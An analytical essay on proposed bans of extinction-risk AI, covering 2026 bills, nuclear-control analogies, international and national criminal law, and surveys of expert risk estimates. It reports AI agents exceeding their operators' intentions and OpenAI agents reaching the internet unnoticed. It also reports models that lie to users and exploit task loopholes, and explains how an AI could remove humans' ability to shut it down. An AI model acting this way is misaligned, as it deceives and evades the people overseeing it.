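# Banning AI that could cause human extinction, and what a nuclear-style control regime would require

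## What would be banned, and why nuclear weapons are the comparison

Several campaign groups, a number of AI researchers and a minority of legislators want governments to ban AI that could cause human extinction. Such a ban would make building certain AI systems, or doing certain kinds of AI research, a crime under national law and a breach of treaty between states. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence permanently, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The same month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill with the same aim (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and the British government said it did not support Sobel's. Supporters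 mostly model their proposals on the control of nuclear weapons.

### The machinery

Developers produce a modern AI model's behaviour in a training run rather than writing it line by line. They start with a huge network of adjustable numbers and feed it data, mainly text, while an automatic procedure nudges the numbers until the outputs improve. The finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy and run.

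Training and running a model both take computing capacity, or compute. Engineers measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Big runs need thousands of AI chips, which are processors that specialise in this arithmetic. Capacity is usually measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants a halt to superintelligence, estimates in its *Summary* of a draft treaty that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at best. At that rate, one chip would need some three hundred years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand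 chips would need about twelve days.

In the strict sense, artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Legal proposals define it more loosely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines it as AI that exceeds human-level performance in "most or all domains". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes AI that only matches human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could plausibly argue that models already on sale meet this much lower standard.

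Such a system might kill people even if its developers only wanted a good assistant. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, but many different goals could produce that behaviour, so a developer cannot tell from the outside which goal the model has ended up with. Whatever the goal is, a capable system will usually get further with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. Because humans use those resources and can switch it off, a system far more able than they are might remove them to pursue its goal, without any malice. MIRI is at the pessimistic end of opinion and thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. But people well outside campaign groups share the underlying worry. The House of Lords Library quotes Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, as saying that AI may never "mean"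 us harm, but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would still be reckless.

There is some evidence for one step of this argument. Over the summer of 2026, the British AI minister told Parliament, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) repeatedly took consequential actions "beyond what their operators intended" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute all reported cases. In one case, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), over 1,000 agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. That account comes from politicians promoting a bill. Taken at face value, the incidents show agents finding routes that nobody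 foresaw or wanted, but they don't show that any existing system could defeat humanity, which is the claim the argument depends on most.

### Three possible targets

A law could aim at a purpose, at a capability, or at research, and these catch very different people.

One option is to ban building AI systems for omnicide, the deliberate killing of all human beings. Such a ban would depend on the developer's intent. It would cover, for example, a doomsday sect that trained a model to design pathogens and organise their release until nobody was left alive. Few people would object to this law, but it would apply to almost no one, because no AI company plans omnicide and a sect that did would probably find it easier to misuse a model that someone else had trained for ordinary reasons.

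A company that means no harm might train a general model to write software and run laboratories, and the model might turn out to be able to overpower every government that might try to stop it. A ban on capability would still apply, and both 2026 bills take this approach. Sanders and Casar's bill covers any system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Sobel's bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. However, a developer may find out what a model can do only after training it, when the banned system already exists. Sanders and Casar seem to allow for this, because their bill would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

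Research is the broadest target. A scientist who publishes a method for training the same model with a hundredth of the compute has built nothing dangerous, but many more laboratories can then afford to. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict such work, as well as research into more efficient AI chips and into training spread across many sites, but not narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Extinction-risk research also includes a company's ordinary next training run, if there is a real chance that it will produce a system able to end humanity. Research is the hardest target to justify, because the state would be punishing people for creating a risk whose size experts disagree about wildly, but it may also be the only one that a government can stop in time.

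### From one sentence to two bills

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They could all sign it partly because it did not commit them to any action.

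Proposals followed within months. Miotti cited the statement and proposed a treaty banning human-level AI, superintelligence and any system above a set amount of compute. An international agency could lift the compute limit if it found compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely. Miotti borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another 2023 draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation.

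The demand for a ban became widely public in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, signed the statement, as did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. A month later MIRI published its draft treaty, which would start with the United States and China and let other countries join.

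Legislators then took up the idea. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders's office drafted in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. On 3 September Sanders announced the superintelligence bill, becoming the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sobel's bill came five days later. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of it, and the campaign group ControlAI published their letter. ControlAI also has its own full draft law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. By late September world leaders at the United Nations were calling for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) replied for the Future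 of Life Institute that talk of pacing and coordination was welcome and that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

The 2023 signatories only ranked AI beside nuclear war, but later drafters borrowed from nuclear law. MIRI modelled the first article of its treaty on the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Sanders and Casar liken their maximum sentence of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), by a former president of Ireland and a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, also points to nuclear weapons as a global risk that governments have managed before.

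### What nuclear control consists of

Non-proliferation means keeping nuclear weapons from spreading to more states, and its main instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, this treaty and some regional ones commit all but ten states never to acquire nuclear weapons. Five of those ten belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets them keep their weapons, and the other five are not parties to any such treaty. All other states may run nuclear power stations, but must declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declarations. The inspectors also look for undeclared facilities, mainly on tips from national intelligence services. MIRI's treaty differs from this model in one large respect, which is that it exempts no states,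 so the United States and China would give up superintelligence along with everyone else.

Washington and Moscow also limited their own arsenals, in a series of treaties that capped the number or types of weapons each could keep ready for use. Under the first, SALT I (1972), each side monitored the other by satellite. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspections for medium-range missiles, and in 1991 START I extended them to long-range missiles, which both sides were more sensitive about. Each state listed its weapons and their locations, and the other side checked. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) points out that such deals are easier to reach because only two parties have to agree, but it also lists the INF Treaty among the agreements that worked for a time and then collapsed. A first agreement on AI between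 the United States and China would look more like these two-party treaties than like a global one.

Test bans restrict the act of exploding a nuclear weapon, which states generally need to do to develop advanced ones. A 1963 treaty prohibited tests in the air, under water and in space, and later agreements capped the size of underground tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all tests, but it still lacked the ratifications it needed when Baker wrote. Analysts can nonetheless detect tests with an international network of 300 sensor stations, which pick up the waves and airborne particles from an explosion. In AI, the closest equivalent to a nuclear test is a large training run, since that is when a new capability first appears.

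### Where the comparison holds

Baker, who did this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, lists what inspectors would face in both cases, and much of it is the same. Nuclear inspectors already check private energy companies as well as governments, and AI inspectors would have to do the same. The equipment also has legitimate uses in both fields. Uranium fuels power stations, and the chips that train a dangerous model also train harmless ones. Finding the equipment therefore proves little, and an inspector has to find out what the owner is doing with it. Both fields also involve secrets. A data centre holds private data and valuable designs, and its owner will not want strangers near them, but states have for decades let foreign inspectors near centrifuges and missiles, with precautions.

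The analogy is strongest for physical inputs, since a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a frontier model, for now, requires a great many AI chips. AI looks easier to control in this respect, because uranium comes from many places, whereas Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. This is why MIRI would control hardware first and treats software as the harder problem. Baker expresses "qualified optimism" that the difficulties of checking an AI treaty could be reduced to ones that nuclear negotiators have managed before. However, Baker considers only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and assumes that engineers will first work out how to inspect those chips without exposing the owners' data.

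### Where it fails

Companies are building AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre, who write about military uses rather than extinction, describe AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, that comes mostly from civilian engineers. A state that signs an AI treaty promises to restrain these companies, even though it may not fully understand their work and would like to tax their profits.

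Lamberth and Scharre find that, in the history of arms control, states weigh how horrible a weapon is against how useful it is, and usefulness tends to matter more. States have widely renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are far worse, because they confer unique political power. That record suggests a ban on AI would fail, given AI's enormous commercial value. Supporters reasonably reply that a superintelligence nobody can control is worth nothing to whoever builds it, and that a narrow ban would leave the profitable systems alone. But this reply will persuade only governments that already believe a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control one will see it as the most valuable technology it could build.

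Unlike a warhead, an AI model can also be copied, so a thief who takes one can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Some developers release open-weight models, whose finished files anyone can download. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for this "irreversible release" among the gaps in British regulation. Nobody can recover a file from ten thousand hard drives the way nuclear inspectors can recover stolen uranium, so an AI ban has to work before or during training.

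From outside, a data centre training a banned model looks like any other data centre. Centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, but Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI.

The last and most fundamental difference is how well the danger is understood. Diplomats negotiated nuclear controls after Hiroshima had shown what the weapon did, and physicists can calculate how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, but no one can calculate how much compute a dangerous AI requires. Miotti's treaty calls its compute limits "imperfect proxies" and provides for a review at least once a year because better training methods keep reducing the compute a dangerous system needs.

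## What existing law says about building a system to kill everyone

Murder is a crime everywhere, so a law against building an AI system to kill everyone would be redundant for most of the plots that anyone has seriously imagined. Police could already arrest a group that was training a model to design a plague, and prosecutors would have plenty of charges to bring against its members. International law has more gaps, because the people who defined its gravest crimes had particular victims in mind and assumed there would be survivors to hold a trial.

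### Who might want one

The philosopher Émile Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that scholars of extinction risk had hardly discussed who would cause human extinction if they could. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, later reviewed the record of violent groups. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo came closest to having both the wish to cause extinction and the means. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, decided that the sect had to bring on the apocalypse. Members sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. In March 1995 they released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

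Fewer people want everyone dead than lists of doomsday groups suggest. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates the aim of causing extinction from those of killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation and starting an apocalyptic war. Even Aum didn't quite aim for extinction, since Asahara hoped to emerge from the final war as a new Christ. The radical environmental group RISE wanted to kill everyone except a small enlightened group who would repopulate the Earth. The Gaia Liberation Front did want everyone dead, and its manifesto calls humanity a "virus", but Kallenborn and Ackerman cite only the manifesto and no attack. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which also often appears on such lists, only urges people to stop having children.

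Kallenborn and Ackerman think a few of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But an attack on that scale would probably take a group, and few ideologies could persuade a whole group to join. They think terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction in the near to medium term. Their estimate depends heavily on how much expertise an attack would need, which AI may well reduce.

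A state might want such a system as a deterrent. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owners would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer, which would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn did not recommend building it. The machine would be frightening, cheap and almost certain to respond, all qualities strategists want in a deterrent, but a single fault or misjudgement would kill everyone, and nobody could call it off.

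The nearest real case is Perimeter, a Soviet system that went on duty in 1985 and is better known as the Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles would still launch in retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, the leaders had to activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the high command failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could send up rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. People still made the final decision, and the missiles had ordinary military targets, although the resulting war might have killed a large part of humanity anyway. Moscow also kept Perimeter secret, which would defeat the purpose of a doomsday deterrent. No state is known to have built Kahn's machine, and *The map of agents which may create x-risks*,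 an online typology, lists "doomsday blackmail" as conceivable but nonexistent.

Some people would welcome AI replacing humanity. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) treats "pro-extinctionist" views as one of the three main positions in the ethics of human extinction. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of modern machine learning, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. But Sutton did not propose killing anyone, and there is no public evidence of a project that aims to. Holding such views is not a crime, and it shouldn't be one in a free country.

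### Sorting the scenarios by intent

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort imagined catastrophes into five categories by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrate each category with a short story. They use "omnicidal" for any event that kills all or almost all humans, intended or not. Each scenario goes into the first category that fits, so the categories cover every case without overlapping.

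| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Does any human aim to kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve | No |
| States | Drone fleets that retaliate automatically turn border clashes into a world war | No |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, with a vaccine for its own staff | No |
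| Individuals | Small groups rehearse a global attack in simulated worlds and then carry it out | Yes |
| An AI system | AI systems take power and later use the remaining people as raw material | No |

Critch and Tsimerman attach no probabilities to these stories, but only one of the five includes a person who wants everyone dead. They count the drone war and the pathogen as intentional because somebody meant to kill somebody, and they cite the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also guilty of murdering bystanders. That doctrine works for a murder charge, but it would not work for a crime of omnicide that required an aim to kill all human beings, since the generals wanted to win and the company wanted its employees to live. In the last story the intent belongs to a machine, which no court can usefully punish.

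### The crimes already on the books

A plan to kill everyone would be hard to prosecute as genocide. The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as acts intended to destroy "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such", in whole or in part. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who sets out to kill all humans also sets out to destroy every ethnic group. But international tribunals take "as such" to mean that attackers choose their victims because of their membership in the group, and a sect that wanted to kill everyone would choose its victims because they are human. A sect that planned to spare one race would be easier to convict, because it would be choosing its victims by race.

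Crimes against humanity need not target a protected group, but they require a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* lists this among the thresholds for existing international crimes. Killing everyone would easily meet it, but building the means to do so is not yet an attack. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, also requires the attack to be part of a state's or organisation's policy of attacking civilians, which rules out most lone individuals. The Statute punishes attempts only once the crime is under way, and it contains no general offence of conspiracy. If police found a half-trained model and a written plan, the court could probably do little. The United States, China and Russia are also not members of the court.

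One influential theory would exclude omnicide from international criminal law even after the killing had begun. The philosopher Larry May argues that an attack harms humanity as a whole only when the attackers pick their victims as members of some smaller group. The political theorist McKinnon (2017), who proposes a new international crime in *Endangering Humanity*, notes that the law would then not cover conduct that endangers everyone. McKinnon rightly criticizes May's theory for this, because an attack on all peoples surely offends against humanity if an attack on one does.

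National law deals better with plans to kill everyone. In England it is a crime for two or more people to agree to commit murder, even if they never begin, their plan could not have worked, and they have not chosen particular victims. This covers a group that wants to kill everyone but lacks the means, as has been true of every such group on record.

A person working alone is harder to prosecute, because conspiracy requires at least two people and the English law of attempt covers only acts that are "more than merely preparatory", which might not include training a model months before an attack. British terrorism law fills much of this gap by making preparation a crime, with a maximum sentence of life. But its definition of terrorism generally requires an aim to influence a government or intimidate the public. Kallenborn and Ackerman see the same difficulty in academic definitions of terrorism,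 many of which require a message to an audience: "if every human is dead, who would hear the message?" Someone who wanted only to kill everyone might fall outside the British definition.

Laws on weapons of mass destruction mostly list the weapons they cover. The main American federal statute covers explosives and similar devices, poisonous chemicals, biological agents and radiation weapons. An AI model is none of these, although a pathogen it helped design would be. If a group planned for its AI to kill by seizing control of drones or power grids, prosecutors would have to rely on laws against murder, conspiracy and computer crime. After the Second World War, the United Nations called for the elimination of all weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A UN definition from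 1948 includes future weapons with comparable effects, but it was only meant for disarmament talks and doesn't prohibit anything.

### A crime of its own

In a 2021 paper, Torres argued that international criminal law should have a separate crime of omnicide, with its own convention. On this view, omnicide differs in important ways from crimes against humanity and from genocide, even on a very large scale. Torres thought the matter urgent because technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses were advancing so fast that many states and private groups might soon be able to end humanity on their own.

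Nobody would be alive to prosecute a completed omnicide or learn from the verdict, so the offence would have to punish preparation. McKinnon, whose proposed crime of "postericide" would also cover recklessness, compares it to drunk driving, where the state punishes the driver for creating a danger even if nobody dies. McKinnon concedes that international criminal law has no precedent for such crimes of endangerment. For deliberate plots, however, the Genocide Convention is a partial model, since it makes conspiracy, attempt and public incitement punishable as well as genocide itself.

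Another model is a proposal to make individuals criminally liable for work on biological and chemical weapons. According to the *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* of that crime, the offence would include developing and producing the weapons as well as using them. Like existing treaties on hijacking and torture, the draft would oblige states to establish jurisdiction over suspects on their territory, regardless of their nationality or where they committed the offence. Britain used the torture treaty to assert jurisdiction over Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean president. A similar clause for omnicide would stop a group from escaping prosecution by moving its computers to a country with weaker laws.

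The threat of prison would hardly deter someone who wants everyone dead. An omnicide law would mainly help by letting police step in early and by deterring accomplices, such as a data-centre owner who knew what a customer was planning. McKinnon also worries that a new offence could drive dangerous conduct into hiding and make it even more dangerous. That is a serious concern with rich companies and officials, but a sect plotting to kill everyone would already be hiding.

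Adding omnicide to the Rome Statute would be slow. Fiji, Samoa and Vanuatu formally proposed adding ecocide, the severe destruction of ecosystems, in September 2024, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Ecocide as the Fifth International Crime* (2025). An amendment of that kind binds only the members that accept it. Omnicide would meet less opposition than ecocide, but few governments would treat it as a priority because national law already covers most plots.

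### Banning a purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 left a similar gap in arms control. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their development, production or stockpiling. States could still legally make biological weapons "just in case", according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The norm against biological weapons*. Drafters who wanted to close the gap could not simply ban germs and poisons, because vaccine makers need germs and factories use poisonous chemicals.

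The treaties on biological and chemical weapons use a general purpose criterion, which bans by purpose rather than by substance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that every riot control agent, such as tear gas, is also a toxic chemical, so the criterion applies to it. Police may therefore use tear gas on a riot, though soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

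The rule's great advantage is that it doesn't go out of date. It applied to synthetic viruses before anyone could make one. A ban on AI systems "of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification" would likewise apply to training methods not yet invented. It would cover the sect's plague-designing model. It would also cover Kahn's machine, which is a weapon even if its owner keeps it only for deterrence.

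However, only one of the criterion's two parts transfers well to AI. If a state claims to be making vaccines but holds tonnes of anthrax, the quantity is evidence of its real purpose. With AI, no quantity of chips is too large for a peaceful purpose, because companies will use as many as they can buy to write software and answer questions. The type of model also reveals little, because the same knowledge of biology helps a model design both drugs and pathogens. Investigators would have to rely on messages, training data and witnesses to prove what the developer intended.

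Even a model plainly trained to do harm might have an innocent explanation. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately build deceptive or dangerous models to study them, much as defensive laboratories grow pathogens to test vaccines. The law has to permit protective work, but doing so also makes cheating easier to hide, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention.

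The criterion would not cover a company that built a superintelligence to sell as an assistant, even if the system later killed everyone. It also would not cover someone who published a powerful model for anyone to download, unless they meant it for a prohibited use.

### A duty that states may already have

Human rights law offers a basis for regulating AI that does not depend on a developer's intent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life already obliges governments to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and regional treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights protect this right.

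The right to life forbids a state's own agents to kill arbitrarily, and it also requires states to protect people from threats that others create. The duty to protect matters more for AI, because private companies do most frontier work and human rights law does not bind them directly. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a rubbish tip and a reservoir close to people's homes. The duty requires governments to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. The Inter-American Court adds that a state can be responsible for serious harm abroad caused by activities on its territory.

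The remaining problem is that nobody can prove the extinction risk is real. Druzin and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental damage in its 2019 guidance on the right to life. Under the same guidance, the duty extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can breach it even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the duty covers grave but uncertain threats in general, and therefore AI.

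This last step is the weakest. The rubbish-tip case followed a methane explosion in Istanbul that killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities of that danger. No comparable report exists for superintelligence. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered threats from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee found violations only of other rights, not of the right to life.

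Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the legal status of precaution is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. In the *Pulp Mills* case (2010) the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues think it would be logical to make AI developers prove their products safe, but existing law doesn't clearly require that.

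Even if the duty exists, governments would have wide discretion over how to meet it. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open, and a licensing scheme might be enough, so their argument doesn't establish that a ban is required. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI mentions bans, but it only obliges each party to assess whether certain uses call for one. The duty would also be hardest to enforce in China and the United States, where enforcement matters most. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, and the United States ratified it with a declaration that American courts cannot apply it directly.

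A more modest reading of the precautionary principle, that it permits regulation but doesn't require it, is much easier to defend. In an asbestos dispute, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A country that banned superintelligence and blocked imports of it would therefore have a reasonable defence against a trade complaint, even if most experts thought the danger remote.

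### Whom a ban by purpose would reach

No major AI developer says it wants to kill anyone. Wasil (2023), an AI policy researcher, notes that some AI executives have called smarter-than-human AI the greatest threat to humanity's existence and have put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. An executive who believes that and builds the system anyway may be behaving appallingly, but does not intend the catastrophe in the legal sense. In English murder cases, a jury may infer intent from foresight only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it, and a 25 per cent chance falls far short of virtual certainty.

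A ban based on a system's purpose would therefore not apply to the AI companies. To stop a company that expects to make a useful product but accepts some chance of killing everyone, a law would have to prohibit taking that risk.

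## Whether the risk justifies a ban on research

A law against taking that risk would punish people who mean well and have hurt nobody, so it needs a stronger defence than a law against murder plots. The usual defence has four premises:

1. If research continues on its present course, the chance that it produces an AI system that kills everyone is not small.
2. Nobody can yet reliably reduce that chance.
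3. Extinction is irreversible, and it would fall on billions of people who never agreed to the gamble.
4. If governments wait for proof of the danger, they may get it only when the dangerous system already exists.

Therefore, the argument concludes, governments should prohibit the research until someone can show that it is safe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, makes this case at length. It supports the second premise by pointing out that developers have failed at far easier problems than controlling a superintelligence, since current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. On the fourth premise, it argues that no method reliably predicts when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control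 everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

The four premises could all be true without justifying a ban. Someone could accept them and still prefer a licensing system, think a ban would lead to more deaths than it prevented, or expect a rival to build the system anyway. The argument also requires the premise that a ban would work better than the alternatives and do less harm than the research. Most serious opponents dispute that premise or the first of the four.

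Polls give some support to the point about consent. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But Americans mostly wanted to slow development rather than stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), so they have not agreed to the present pace or asked for a ban. Most people outside the United States, who make up 96% of humanity, have not been asked.

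### What researchers and executives estimate

Supporters of a ban most often cite *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In autumn 2023 the team wrote to researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778, or 15%, replied. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of those who answered, 38% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The median answer was 5% and the mean 9%.

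The 38% figure, which is often misquoted, is the share of researchers who gave the worst outcome a chance of 10% or more. Only one respondent in ten gave it a chance of 25% or more. The survey's wording could also include disasters short of extinction.

Grace and colleagues therefore also asked more direct questions, each to a different random group. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should be lower than the first. It was twice as high, which suggests many people chose a number that felt about right.

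Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which the wording of the question changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other rare events.

Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. When researchers put a similar question to people at a public event at Harvard, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who go to an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most. AI researchers may be biased in the other direction, because people who are optimistic about a field tend to join it, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many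 skilled researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Respondents to the 2023 survey who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, either because they had learned something or because worried people think about it more.

Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports on a survey at University College London in which 3,718 AI researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. These answers are compatible with the results above, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction some decades away can still worry more about fake videos, which are already here.

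Newer surveys add less evidence than their headlines suggest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They put 18 of the risks above 10% if companies and governments carried on as usual. However, a catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a cyberattack could do that much financial damage without killing anyone. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 survey, 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity and 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but opinion has probably shifted towards slowing down.

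Company leaders give higher figures than the median researcher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk about 20% (Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). At the extremes, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these estimates count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton, who says 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

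The estimates show that the worry is common among people who know the technology, including some who would make a lot of money if it proved unfounded. But we can't tell from them whether the true chance is closer to 10% or 0.1%, and the case for a ban depends heavily on which it is.

### A comparison with nuclear reactors

Scher and colleagues think accepting even a 10% chance of extinction would be "wholly inconsistent" with how governments treat other dangers. They cite the nuclear industry as an example, where regulators require strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and far less deadly.

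The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines allow each reactor about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious core damage, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a large early release of radioactive material. Suppose each such release eventually killed 10,000 people, which is roughly the World Health Organization's upper estimate for Chernobyl. If all the world's 440 or so reactors only just met the release limit, the expected toll would be 440 × 10,000 ÷ 100,000, or 44 deaths a year.

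For AI, take a chance of extinction over the next century, spread it evenly over the hundred years and multiply by eight billion lives.

| Chance of extinction over a century | Chance per year | Compared with the release limit for one reactor | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times higher | 8 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | The same | 80,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 10 million | 100 times lower | 800 |

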